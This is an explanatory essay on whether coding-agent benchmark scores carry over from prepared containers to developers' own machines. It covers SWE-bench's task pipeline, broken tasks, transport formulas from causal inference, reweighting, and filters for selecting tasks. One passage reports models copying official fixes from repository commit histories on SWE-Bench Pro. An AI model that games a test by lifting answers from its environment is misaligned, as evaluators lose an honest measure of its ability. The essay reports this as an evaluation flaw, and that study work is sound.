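# Do Coding Agent Benchmark Results Transfer to Real Developer Environments?

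## What a coding benchmark runs and what developers run

A coding agent is a large language model connected to software that lets it work on a computer. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (Ge, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes such agents as completing programming tasks through shell commands, file operations and test runs, whereas earlier assistants mostly produced snippets for a person to check and repair. In a large yearly survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 73% of the respondents who use coding assistants or agents use them every day (*The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!*, 2026).

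Buyers and researchers compare coding agents mainly by benchmark scores. A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with a fixed grading method, and the score is usually the share of tasks an agent solves. Most of these tasks run inside a container, an isolated, disposable software environment that starts from a saved image so that every run begins in the same state. Developers run the same agents on their own laptops and on company servers, in projects that have accumulated oddities over years. The container is the source setting, where the score is measured, and the developer's machine is the target setting, which people want to draw conclusions about. Whether a score carries over depends first on what the measurement involved.

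### One task from start to finish

SWE-bench, released in 2023, is the best-known benchmark of this kind. It consists of issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, each paired with the pull request (a set of code changes) that resolved it.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces one task, pylint-4551. Pylint checks Python code for mistakes and comes with a tool called pyreverse, which draws diagrams of a program's classes. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, which programmers use to declare what kind of value a variable holds, such as text or a number.

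1. The evaluator starts a container from the saved image. It holds a Linux system, Python 3.9, the packages that pylint needs, and the pylint repository at a fixed commit (a saved state of the code) from just before the fix.
2. The agent receives the text of the issue. It does not see the tests that will decide the outcome.
3. The agent works. It might search for the code that draws the diagrams, write a short script that reproduces the complaint, edit a file or two and run the project's existing tests.
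4. When the agent stops, the evaluator collects its patch, meaning the lines it added and removed.
5. The evaluator applies the patch and runs two sets of tests. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass after a correct change. The regression tests pass both before and after, and catch damage to everything else.
6. The task counts as solved only if every one of these tests passes. The share of tasks solved in this way is the resolve rate.

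The grading in this example is flawed because the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name that the project's developers chose and that doesn't appear in the issue. An agent can repair the diagrams correctly but fail with an import error because it gave its function a different name.

In the same task, the user encountered the bug in a different environment from the one where the agent fixes it. The version details in the user's complaint show Python 3.6 built with Microsoft's compiler, which means a Windows machine, while the benchmark's error trace comes from Python 3.9 in a Linux directory. This difference hardly matters for a bug about type hints, but it could matter a great deal for one about file paths or line endings.

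Terminal-Bench, the other widely used design, uses no issues or pull requests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes a task in version 2.0 as a folder containing an instruction, a container environment built with Docker, and a test script. The instruction might call for a working web server, for instance. The agent has to understand the state of the machine, including its files and running processes, and plan the steps itself. The test script then checks whether the machine has ended up as the instruction required. The state of the machine is therefore a large part of what the agent produces, whereas in SWE-bench the agent produces a change to a repository.

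### Model, harness, task and environment

Each attempt has four parts: a model, a harness, a task and an environment. The model produces text. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, runs its commands and manages its context, which is the text the model can take into account at any moment. Claude Code from Anthropic and Codex CLI from OpenAI are harnesses. The model and harness together make up the agent. The task is the request plus the standard for judging the answer. The environment is everything else the agent's commands touch.

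Terminal-Bench results are reported for a named pair of model and harness because, as Epoch AI explains, the choice of harness can change performance. People still quote scores by model name. Epoch's own model pages list only the best pair for each model version, which is a sensible summary of what a model can do but a poor guide for a developer who uses a different harness.

The environment is the easiest of the four to overlook, because it hardly existed in older tests of language models. The examiner's computer does not affect a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. But an agent runs commands, and the output of each one becomes part of the text from which the model produces the next. The same model in the same harness on the same task can therefore succeed on one machine and fail on another. For example, if a package fails to install because the machine has no compiler, the agent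 has an error message instead of a working package, and every later step starts from there. It may find a way round the problem, spend its remaining time on it, or write the fix without running any tests.

The environment also affects grading, which involves running tests. OpenAI says that some tests in the original SWE-bench could fail spuriously depending on the Python version and whether they ran on Linux or Windows. Epoch AI bases its *SWE-bench Verified* results on the 484 of 500 tasks that it validated on its own infrastructure. The excluded tasks are about 3% of the benchmark, which is larger than many of the score gaps that companies highlight in launch announcements.

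The image can also contain the answer to the task. A repository normally includes its commit history, and if that history includes later commits, the official fix may be among them. The testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after it found models copying solutions from commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

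An environment feature is any property of the setting, other than the model and the task, that may change the outcome, such as the operating system, memory, installed tools, network access, or anything left in the repository from earlier work.

### The machines and projects developers have

Developers work in many different environments. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) drew 30,903 responses from 169 countries. Of those who answered a question about their employer, 10.5% work alone, 16.8% work in organisations of fewer than 20 people, and 13.9% work for employers with 10,000 or more. A freelancer usually controls the whole machine, while a developer at a bank may need permission to install a text editor.

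Stack Overflow reports that JavaScript is the most used language, at 62% of respondents, with SQL, HTML/CSS and Python at 58% each. Most respondents evidently use several. The original SWE-bench and its later subset contain only Python projects, so they cover a language that most developers use but leave out much of those developers' weekly work. Among respondents, 67% use AI to generate code in areas they know and 61% use it to debug, but only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems. Issue-fixing benchmarks test work close to the first two uses.

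Developers' operating systems are harder to pin down, because survey results depend heavily on who responds. In Stack Overflow's 2024 survey, 59.2% of respondents used Windows for personal work and 47.6% for professional work (Willie, *Developer OS Preference Statistics*, 2025). In September 2026 Gergely Orosz, author of the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, asked his followers on X which system they write code on. According to a Chinese news report, 新浪网's *微软拼命改造Windows讨好开发者* (2026), 61.6% of the roughly 4,000 voters chose macOS and 24.2% chose Linux, which leaves at most 14.2% for Windows. Both sets of figures can be accurate, since Orosz's voters were self-selected from one writer's followers and the polls were taken two years apart. An evaluator who wants a benchmark to match what developers use therefore has to specify which group of developers it should represent.

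The two big surveys differ in a similar way on tools. JetBrains, which makes programming software, published its 2026 report in November, with 28,945 respondents. DoNews' *JetBrains发布2026开发者报告* (2026) puts Claude Code at 39% and GitHub Copilot at 21%, while Stack Overflow's figures are 66% and 59%. The percentages probably have different bases (all developers in one survey, agent users in the other), but the samples also differ. Although JetBrains weights its answers by geography, employment, language and use of its products, its *State of Developer Ecosystem Report* (2025) warned that its customers may have been more likely to respond.

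Developers are familiar with containers. Stack Overflow's 2025 report called Docker "near-universal" after its use rose by 17 points in a year, though AWSInsider (2025) quotes the report's own caution that merged survey categories explain part of the increase. Using Docker does not put developers in benchmark conditions, because they often keep a database in a container and edit the code outside it, on the laptop, where an agent started from the terminal can access both. The laptop's operating system also doesn't show where the code runs, since many people on Windows or macOS run their code in a Linux container.

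A prepared benchmark container takes away several things that a developer's agent has to deal with:

- Setup. Somebody has already installed the right versions and made the tests run. In an old project that can take longer than the fix.
- Credentials. The task needs no cloud login and no password for a private package registry.
- Unrelated files. The image holds one repository in a clean state, whereas a working folder may also hold half-finished edits, old build output and a second copy of the project.
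- Network limits. Company firewalls block some downloads and redirect others. The image already has the packages that the task needs.
- Other people's edits. Nobody merges a change to the same file while the agent is working on it.

The container also takes away help, so this list does not prove that benchmarks overstate agents' ability. Stack Overflow found that 72% of respondents look to the people they work with for specific answers, 63% to code and 60% to documentation. An agent in a SWE-bench container has no colleague to consult and no user who can explain what the issue meant. Ge and colleagues count databases and domain knowledge as parts of a software project alongside its code, and a benchmark image rarely has much of either. A developer's environment can be harder or easier for an agent than the benchmark, and nobody can tell which without testing.

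### The benchmarks in use in late 2026

For about eighteen months, the standard number was the resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that engineers kept after reviewing 1,699 from SWE-bench. OpenAI launched it in August 2024 with *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* and retired it on 23 February 2026. OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks that one of its models often failed found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. This was a deliberately difficult subset, but the faulty tasks, about 82 in all, make up 16% of the full 500, which is enough to make comparisons unreliable between agents that all score around 80%. All the leading models OpenAI examined could also reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the task text, for some tasks, so a higher score might reflect exposure to the tasks in training.

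OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Its public set has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates that post to 8 July 2026.

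By November 2026, the index in Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* combined three newer benchmarks with equal weight. FrontierCode-AA 2.0 has 132 software engineering tasks, Terminal-Bench 4.1 has 66 terminal tasks, and SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA has 124 technical questions. Each score is the mean of three attempts per task, and the firm compares harnesses separately from models. Its time per task excludes environment startup, which is fair to the agents but omits a delay that developers experience.

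AI companies also publish scores on tests that nobody else can see. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, lists several, including OpenAI's "Expert-SWE (Internal)", on which GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 68.5%. A private benchmark may well resemble real work more closely than a public one, but outsiders cannot check. Without a description of the benchmark's setting, they also cannot compare it with their own.

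### Level, difference and ranking

Asking whether a benchmark score transfers can mean asking about the level, the difference or the ranking. The level is an agent's success rate, the difference is the gap between two agents, here in percentage points, and the ranking is the order of several agents. As a hypothetical example, suppose that agents A, B and C solve 70%, 60% and 50% of a benchmark's tasks, and that four companies then each measure the agents on the company's own work.

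| Setting | A | B | C | What transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 70% | 60% | 50% | |
| Company 1 | 70% | 60% | 50% | Level, difference and ranking |
| Company 2 | 50% | 40% | 30% | Difference and ranking |
| Company 3 | 50% | 46% | 20% | Ranking only |
| Company 4 | 40% | 45% | 20% | None of them in full |

If every agent's level transfers, so do the differences between agents, and if the differences transfer, so does the ranking. Neither implication holds in reverse. At Company 3, a buyer who picks A based on the benchmark picks correctly, but gains only 4 points over B instead of the benchmark's 10, and may be paying far too much for them.

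People need different things from a score, and often less than they assume. A team choosing between two equally priced agents needs only the ranking. A team deciding whether the better agent is worth twice the price needs the size of the difference. Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a vendor's slides and reorganises a team on the assumption that the model can take over bug triage. The director is relying on the absolute level of the score, which is the most demanding of these three uses.

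Whether a difference between two success rates transfers can depend on whether it is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. If a harsher setting halves every success rate, A falls from 70% to 35% and B from 60% to 30%. The gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 5, but A still solves seven tasks for every six that B solves. Anyone who reports that a difference did or did not transfer should say which measure they used.

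Some score differences are also too uncertain to predict a difference in developers' environments. On 66 tasks, with one attempt at each, the score of an agent that truly solves 60% of tasks like these has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 66), or about 6 percentage points. Repeated attempts reduce the error from luck within each task, but not the error from having only 66 tasks. Two agents 3 points apart on a benchmark of that size may change order from one run to the next, even in the same container.

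## What must hold for a score to carry over

People use a benchmark score to draw conclusions about other tasks of the same kind in the same container, or about a different setting, such as the projects on a developer's laptop. The standard error, about 6 percentage points on a 66-task benchmark, applies to the first kind of conclusion. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) gives the usual names for the two problems, generalisability and transportability. Adding tasks to a benchmark shrinks the standard error but doesn't reduce the differences between a Linux container and a Windows laptop.

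### Persons, settings, treatments and outcomes

Social scientists faced this problem long before anyone tested a coding agent. A standard account is Shadish, Cook and Campbell's textbook on field experiments, *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (2002). They treat external validity as whether a causal relationship holds over variation in persons, settings, treatments and outcomes. They observe that most experiments are very local, conducted in one place with one version of a treatment, a few measures and whichever participants were convenient. Readers usually want to know whether the result holds for other people and places.

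An agent benchmark is local in all four respects.

| Dimension | In a coding benchmark | In a developer's work |
|---|---|---|
| Persons | Issues from public repositories | The team's own requests about private code |
| Settings | A prepared Linux container | Laptops and servers with their own tools, permissions and network rules |
| Treatments | One version of a model in one harness, with fixed limits on time and text | Whatever version the vendor serves that week, with the developer's settings |
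| Outcomes | The required tests pass | A colleague accepts the change and it keeps working |

Tasks appear in the row for persons because Shadish and colleagues often replace "persons" with "units", a term they take from the psychologist Lee Cronbach. A unit is whatever receives the treatment, which in a benchmark is a task. People still matter because someone wrote each request. Time affects all four rows because the model, the project and the team's habits can each change between the benchmark run and the decision based on it.

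Suppose that a benchmark stops every agent after a fixed number of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Whether this is a problem of internal or external validity depends on what the benchmark is supposed to measure, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. If it is supposed to measure an agent's general ability, the limit makes the score a poor measure even within the benchmark, which is a failure of internal validity. If it is supposed to measure only how the agent performs under that limit, the score is correct, and the open question is whether it holds for a developer who sets no limit. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which applies the textbook's framework to trials with human participants, recommends that each study name the population,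 task, organisation and AI implementation for which its findings should hold. Benchmark publishers could add a paragraph giving the same information for their scores.

Generalising can mean moving from a broad case to a narrow one. Shadish and colleagues repeat Cronbach's example of a study that compares large groups of pupils at public and private schools, when each parent wants to know which school suits one child. A team leader reading a leaderboard likewise wants to know which agent suits one team.

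The cleanest solution would be to draw tasks, machines and outcomes at random from the work that matters. Shadish and colleagues recommend random sampling wherever it is feasible, but they concede that researchers rarely manage it for settings or treatments, often because no list exists to draw from. In practice, they argue, scientists rely on five other principles, all of which have obvious uses here:

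- They judge surface similarity, for instance whether the container runs the same Linux release as the company's servers.
- They rule out differences that cannot matter. A Windows user reported the type-hint bug in pylint, but an agent can fix it on Linux.
- They look for distinctions that limit a result, such as a project that builds only on Windows.
- They interpolate between tested values, say from machines with 8 and 32 gigabytes of memory to one with 16. Extrapolating to a machine with 2 is much riskier.
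- They develop and test explanations of why the result came out as it did.

An evaluator who follows these principles knows what to look at, but still cannot use an agent's 70% score in a container to calculate its success rate on a company's laptops.

### A diagram of what differs

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) complain in *External Validity* that the older literature consists mainly of "threats", accounts of what may go wrong when someone carries a result elsewhere. They write that listing threats makes an author look prudent, while stating the assumptions that would justify the transfer invites criticism. They prefer to state the assumptions and derive what follows.

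Their starting point is a causal diagram, which has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. A simple one for coding agents has five variables:

- M is the model. The harness stays the same, so choosing a model means choosing an agent.
- T is the task.
- E is the type of environment, such as a Linux container or a Windows laptop.
- W is setup success, meaning whether the agent gets the project to build and its tests to run.
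- Y is the test outcome, pass or fail.

The other four variables each have an arrow to Y. M and E also have arrows to W, because both the model and the machine affect whether the project builds. Every missing arrow represents an assumption. For example, the missing arrow from T to W represents the assumption that the difficulty of a request does not affect the difficulty of the setup.

Pearl and Bareinboim write `P(y | do(m))` for the probability of an outcome when somebody assigns m to every case. This probability can differ from `P(y | m)`, the success rate among developers who chose m, because those developers may have easier projects. A benchmark run yields `P(y | do(m))` because the evaluator gives every model the same tasks.

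A selection diagram is a causal diagram with extra square nodes, each pointing to a variable whose mechanism may differ between the source setting and the target setting. A square pointing to E means that the benchmark and the company may have different mixes of machines. Leaving out a square at Y means assuming that, given the same model, task, machine and setup result, the chance of passing is the same in both places. Drawing a square at every variable means assuming that the two settings have nothing in common, so no result can carry over. Benchmark scores alone don't show where the squares belong, so placing them requires knowledge of the two settings.

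### The transport formula

Pearl and Bareinboim introduce the method with the example of a medical trial. Researchers in Los Angeles estimate the effect of a treatment for each age group and want to know its effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment works equally well for people of the same age in both cities, the researchers can weight the Los Angeles results by New York's age distribution without running a second trial.

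For coding agents, environment types take the place of ages. Suppose that the selection diagram has a single square, at E. Write P for probabilities in the benchmark and P* for probabilities in the developers' setting. Then:

```
P*(y | do(m)) = Σ_e P*(y | do(m), e) · P*(e | do(m))    (1)
              = Σ_e P*(y | do(m), e) · P*(e)            (2)
              = Σ_e P(y | do(m), e)  · P*(e)            (3)
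```

Line 1 splits overall success by environment type, which is always valid. Line 2 holds because assigning a model to a developer doesn't change the developer's machine. Line 3 replaces the success rates in the target with those from the benchmark, which is allowed because no square points to T, W or Y. An agent's expected success rate is therefore the average of its benchmark success rates in each type of environment, weighted by how common that type is among the target developers.

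A company can use benchmark results to predict an agent's success rate on its own machines if two conditions hold. The agent must succeed at the same rate on each type of environment in the benchmark and at the company (invariance), and the benchmark must include every type of environment the company has, which statisticians call overlap. The company can then make the prediction without running the agent, by counting its machines of each type and weighting the benchmark's success rate for each type by its share of the total.

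The formula gives one agent's level of performance. Subtracting the results for two agents gives the difference between them, and ordering the results for several agents gives a ranking.

A benchmark score carries over unchanged to developers' own settings if both have the same mix of environments, or if the environment makes no difference to success. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013) call this special case direct transportability in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*. An engineering director who reorganises a team around "70% on SWE-bench Verified" is assuming that one of these conditions holds. The benchmark cannot support either assumption because it includes only one type of environment, the prepared container.

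Counting the machines developers use now may not show where they will use an agent. According to *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026), writing down a probability distribution over future inputs does not establish that the inputs will follow it, partly because users adapt to the system's responses and its interface. For example, a developer who comes to trust an agent may start using it on an old Windows build that everyone had avoided. The mix of environments then depends on the agent, and the step from line 1 to line 2 fails.

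If the company's requests also differ in kind from the benchmark's tasks, a second square points to T, and the sum has to run over combinations of task type and environment type. Four kinds of task, three operating systems and two network policies make 24 combinations. If tasks are spread evenly, a benchmark of 500 has about 21 per combination, and one of 66 has fewer than three.

### An invented example in which the order flips

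In this invented example, agent A solves 70% of tasks on Linux and 40% on Windows, while agent B solves 65% on Linux and 55% on Windows. Both conditions hold, and only the share of work on Windows varies from company to company.

| Share of work on Windows | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 65% | A by 5 points |
| 10% | 67% | 64% | A by 3 points |
| 25% | 62.5% | 62.5% | Tie |
| 50% | 55% | 60% | B by 5 points |
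| 100% | 40% | 55% | B by 15 points |

A's lead shrinks by 0.2 points for every percentage point of work that moves to Windows, so its 5-point lead is gone at 25%. The operating system is an effect modifier, meaning that it changes the gap between the agents as well as their scores. A benchmark run entirely on Linux would correctly rank A first for Linux work, but that ranking would be wrong for any company with more than a quarter of its work on Windows.

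Developer surveys report Windows figures on both sides of that line. If these figures were shares of work, and all other work were on Linux, A would lead by about 2 points among voters in Gergely Orosz's poll (at most 14.2% on Windows). B would lead by about 4.5 points among Stack Overflow's 2024 respondents (47.6% on Windows).

If A had led on both systems, it would have led overall under any mix, because the formula gives both agents the same weights. This doesn't hold for records of ordinary use, because developers choose their own agents. A larger share of A's users than of B's may be on Windows, so A's overall success rate can be lower even though A does better on each system.

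### An invented example with an untested environment

In another invented example, Linux accounts for 60% of a company's work and Windows for 40%. Agent A scores 70% on Linux, and nobody has tested it on Windows. Overlap fails, so the formula gives only a range. The Linux work contributes 0.6 × 70% = 42 percentage points. The Windows work contributes between 0 points, if A fails every task there, and 40 points, if it solves them all. A's overall success rate therefore lies between 42% and 82%.

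This range is 40 points wide because nobody tested 40% of the work. Adding more Linux tasks would make the 70% more precise but leave the range about as wide. The range is even wider when comparing two agents. If B scores 65% on Linux and is also untested on Windows, A's overall lead could be anything from −37 to +43 points.

An evaluator can narrow the range by assuming that A does no better on Windows than on Linux, which lowers the upper limit to 70%. Collecting data is better. If A solves 15 of 30 representative Windows tasks, its estimated success rate there is 50%, plus or minus about 18 points at 95% confidence. Since Windows is 40% of the work, that uncertainty comes to about 7 points overall. The overall estimate is then 62% plus or minus 7 points, a range of about 14 points instead of 40, before counting any error in the Linux figure.

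### Features that the agent itself changes

An agent can't change a laptop from Windows to Linux, but it can, for instance, install a missing compiler so that the project builds. Whether setup succeeds therefore depends partly on what the agent does.

This causes no trouble if setup works the same way in both settings, because the benchmark's success rate for each environment type already averages over successful and failed setups. Trouble comes when setup is harder in the target, which means a square at W. The formula becomes:

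```
P*(y | do(m)) = Σ_e Σ_w P(y | do(m), e, w) · P*(w | do(m), e) · P*(e)
```

The new middle term is the chance that the particular agent succeeds at setup in the target environment. Pearl and Bareinboim derive the same correction for a drug that works partly through a biological marker such as cholesterol. If the relation between drug and marker changes in the new population, researchers have to weight by the marker levels the drug produces there, not by the population's general levels.

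Weighting by an average across agents can hide a real difference between them. In another invented example, agents C and D both solve 70% of tasks when the project builds and 20% when it doesn't. At one company, C gets 90% of projects to build and D gets 60%, so C solves 65% of tasks overall and D solves 50%. An analyst who used the average build rate of 75% for both would predict 57.5% for each.

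The company could measure its build rates with fairly little work by having each agent attempt only the setup. It could also estimate them from logs of ordinary use, but it would then have to assume that developers whose projects are hard to set up don't favour one of the agents.

A prepared container has a more basic flaw as a source, which is that setup always succeeds there. The benchmark therefore has no data on what agents do when setup fails, and overlap does not hold for any task in which the developer's setup would break. Leaving out an arrow from T to W also assumes that harder requests don't tend to come from projects that are harder to build. If they do, the tasks with successful setups are unusually easy, and the sum has to run over task types as well.

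For more complex diagrams, Bareinboim and Pearl give an algorithm that either returns a valid transport formula or shows that none exists under the stated assumptions.

### A changed mix and a changed mechanism

Weighting corrects for a changed mix of environments, such as a company that has a larger share of Windows machines than the benchmark, but not for a changed mechanism, where the same agent has a different chance of success on the same task in the same type of environment.

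However, whether two environments count as "the same type" depends on how finely the evaluator describes them. Suppose half the Windows machines behind A's 40% in the first invented example gave the agent administrator rights, and A solves 55% of tasks with those rights and 25% without them. A bank that gives agents no such rights would get 25% on Windows rather than 40%, even though its machines carry the same label. If the evaluator records administrator rights as well as operating system, the bank simply has a different mix of the same types, and the formula works again.

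Pearl and Bareinboim make the same point with language skills. In their example, skill is only a proxy for age, and age determines how people respond to the treatment. If New Yorkers acquire the skill younger than Angelenos do, people with equal skill will differ in age between the two cities, so results for each skill level don't carry over. An operating system's name is often a similar proxy for a bundle of permissions, command-line tools and security software. Pearl and Bareinboim also show that two causal diagrams can fit the recorded data equally well but require different formulas, so an evaluator can't rely on that data alone and has to find out what is on the machines.

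Describing the benchmark and the target setting in more detail does not account for every difference between them. A vendor may update the model after the benchmark run. A company may require a senior engineer to approve each change, which changes the outcome being measured. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* stresses how much the standard theory assumes, namely that source and target have the same variables and the same diagram, and differ only in known mechanisms. If a colleague edits the file while the agent is working, the variables are no longer the same, because a benchmark container has no such colleague. The only remedy in such cases is to collect data in the target setting.

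### Reweighting and doubly robust estimation

With more than a few features, most combinations contain too few tasks for a separate success rate. Statisticians then work with individual runs.

Reweighting weights each benchmark run by how common its features are in the target environment divided by how common they are in the benchmark. If 80% of the runs were on Linux and 20% on Windows, but a company's work is 40% Linux and 60% Windows, each Linux run gets a weight of 0.5 and each Windows run a weight of 3. The weighted average of the outcomes estimates the agent's success rate at the company.

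This works badly when a few runs carry most of the weight. By a common rule of thumb, an estimate from 100 runs with those weights is about as precise as one from 50 equally weighted runs. If only 5 of the 100 had been on Windows, each would need a weight of 12, and the estimate would be about as precise as one from 14 equally weighted runs.

The alternative is to fit a statistical model that predicts success from the features of a run, and then average its predictions over the company's own tasks and machines. This avoids extreme weights but is only as good as the model. Doubly robust estimation combines the two approaches. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, adapt it to the evaluation of AI systems. In simplified form, their estimator is:

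```
estimate = average of μ(x) over the target's records
         + average of w(x) · (y − μ(x)) over the benchmark's runs
```

Here x stands for the recorded features, μ(x) the predicted success rate, w(x) the weight and y the actual result. If the predictions are right, the errors y − μ(x) average out to zero and the second line vanishes, even with poor weights. If the weights are right, the second line cancels any bias in the predictions. The estimate is therefore sound when either part is good enough. More exactly, the product of the weight error and the prediction error has to shrink faster than one over the square root of the sample size.

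Guerdan and colleagues tested the method on ratings of chatbot conversations, not on coding agents. One of their three datasets was fully simulated, one used a language model's ratings in place of human ones, and one had real human ratings that the researchers censored in controlled ways. They measured how often a nominal 95% confidence interval contained the true value. With plain reweighting, it did so 0%, 0% and 7% of the time. With the best doubly robust version, which also used ratings from language models posing as particular kinds of people, the rates were 100%, 93% and 86%. A more conventional doubly robust version reached only 32% on the human ratings. It estimated the two components of each weight separately and divided one by the other, which is unstable when the features are as complex as text. Repositories and error messages are also complex text, so the same instability is likely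 when evaluating coding agents.

Weighting and prediction both still require the conditions of the transport formula to hold. Guerdan and colleagues assume that ratings depend on the recorded features in the same way in both populations, which is the invariance condition. Failures of overlap are easier to miss with prediction than with weighting. If there are no Windows runs, there is nothing to reweight, but a prediction model fitted to Linux runs will still return a number for Windows, with no sign that it is a guess.

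### An earlier test on configurable software

Before coding agents existed, *Transfer Learning for Performance Modeling of Configurable Systems* (Javidian, Jamshidi and Valtorta, 2019) tested this theory on four ordinary programs with many settings: SPEAR, which solves logic problems; the database SQLite; the video encoder x264; and the machine-learning library XGBoost. The researchers measured performance, mostly running time, under thousands of combinations of settings, including all 16,384 combinations of SPEAR's 14 options. They compared results across 65 changes of hardware, workload or software version, using algorithms that infer a causal diagram from data.

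Usually fewer than six settings mattered. In one environment, only four of x264's 16 options affected encoding time. Javidian and colleagues also conclude that the effects of settings carry over between environments "with high confidence", but their detailed results support a weaker claim. They placed the square node at performance itself, which means assuming that the mechanism producing the outcome may differ between environments. Under that assumption, a researcher cannot apply success rates or running times from the source to the target. The relations they found transportable were what Pearl and Bareinboim call trivially transportable, meaning that a researcher can estimate them from observations in the target alone.

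So the study gives no evidence that a measurement on one machine predicts the measurement on another. It does suggest that measurements in the source environment can identify the few features worth measuring in the target. Even that may not extend to coding agents, since the study covered running time and not success at open-ended tasks. Javidian and colleagues also set the options themselves, so they could learn the options' effects from observation alone. Developers choose their own agents, and their reasons for choosing them may also affect the results, so observation alone may not reveal an agent's effect.

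### The case for trusting rankings

Pearl and Bareinboim describe their analysis as a worst case, because it allows every variable to modify the effect of every other. If we assume less interaction, we can carry over more. The differences between agents' scores carry over if a harsher environment lowers every score by the same number of points. The ranking carries over under a weaker assumption, that whichever of two agents scores higher in the source also scores higher in the target. Shadish and colleagues also distinguish between whether an effect keeps its size and whether it keeps its direction.

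Ndzomga (2026) argues in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* that rankings are more trustworthy than scores. Benchmark scores are biased measures of ability, he reasons, because the tasks are a convenience sample, some grading is faulty, and the harness influences the result. A ranking is less affected by this bias because multiplying every score by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change the order. Rankings are also what most people want from a leaderboard.

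His evidence comes from eight benchmarks, 33 harnesses and more than 70 model configurations. The largest set is Terminal-Bench 2.0, with 101 agents and 89 tasks, and several of the others test web browsing or customer service instead of coding. For each benchmark, he used agents' results on some of the tasks to predict their scores on the whole benchmark, then checked the predictions on agents he had held back. The table gives the rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted order is perfect, and R², which is 1 when the predicted scores are perfect and 0 when they are no better than giving every agent the average score.

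| Agents held back | Rank correlation | R² |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| All those with a particular harness | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Those submitted later | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| A random fifth | 0.90 | 0.54 |

The ranking of agents carried over much better than their scores. On one web-browsing benchmark, R² for unfamiliar harnesses was below zero, while the rank correlation stayed above 0.90. These results come from the best task-selection method for each benchmark, which still put up to 10% of agent pairs in the wrong order. Averaged over all the methods Ndzomga tried, including some poor ones, between 13% and 14% of pairs were in the wrong order for unfamiliar harnesses.

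This is good evidence that a benchmark can rank agents with fewer tasks, but it is only indirect evidence about developers' machines, because nobody in the study moved an agent from Linux to Windows or from a clean repository to a cluttered one. The selected tasks are also part of the full benchmark that they predict (39 of the 89 in Terminal-Bench), which raises the correlations. Agents are also easy to rank roughly correctly when they range from very weak to very strong, but most buyers are choosing among the top few, where gaps are small and wrong orderings are probably concentrated.

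The argument fails when a change of setting costs one agent more than another, by more than the gap between them. In the first invented example, moving from Linux to Windows costs A 30 points and B only 10. The difference of 20 is four times A's lead on Linux. Several ordinary causes could produce unequal losses like these:

- Kirgis and colleagues cite evidence that vendors' training of their own models can lower performance in open-source harnesses. A change of harness may then hurt some models more than others.
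- They also report that where time limits cut runs short, small gains in efficiency produce large differences in success. A slower machine would hit hardest the agents that were already close to the limit.
- If one model has memorised more of a benchmark's fixes than another, its score falls further on private code.

Agents have changed rank both in experiments on Windows machines and in experiments with more realistic requests. A ranking is therefore more likely to hold in a new setting when the gap between scores is large. An agent that leads by 30 points in the container will probably still lead on a developer's laptop, because the order would reverse only if it lost over 30 points more than its rival. A 3-point lead is weak evidence of which agent is better in any setting other than the one where it was measured.

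## Audits of which repositories and tasks enter benchmarks

The transport formula can weight only the kinds of task and environment that a benchmark contains. Benchmark builders exclude much ordinary software work before any agent runs, mostly because they can't grade it automatically. Several have published how many candidates they dropped at each step, and these counts show how strongly the selection favours tidy projects.

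### Five filters

Most benchmarks that take their tasks from GitHub use some version of SWE-bench's recipe. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RepoLaunch*, document a recent one. RepoLaunch is a Microsoft system whose AI agents install a project's dependencies, compile it and run its tests. The researchers used it to add six language groups and a set of Windows tasks to SWE-bench-Live, a benchmark that keeps taking new tasks from GitHub. Each candidate has to pass five filters:

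1. An issue linked to a merged change. The researchers start from public repositories with more than 1,000 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks) in which one language makes up over 60% of the code. They collect merged pull requests that relate to an issue. Work that a team agreed on in a meeting never enters, and neither does anything from an obscure project.
2. A clear description. A language model compares the issue with the tests. It rejects the task if the tests demand something that the issue doesn't mention, or if the issue gives the answer away.
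3. A repository that builds. RepoLaunch's setup agent has 60 steps on Linux, or 90 on Windows, to get the project running in a container, and no command may take longer than 30 minutes. Most of the project's existing tests have to pass.
4. Tests that run reliably. The system must be able to rebuild the project after an edit, rerun the tests and read off the result of each one. Some other builders also repeat the tests and discard tasks whose results vary.
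5. A fail-to-pass test. The merged change must come with at least one.

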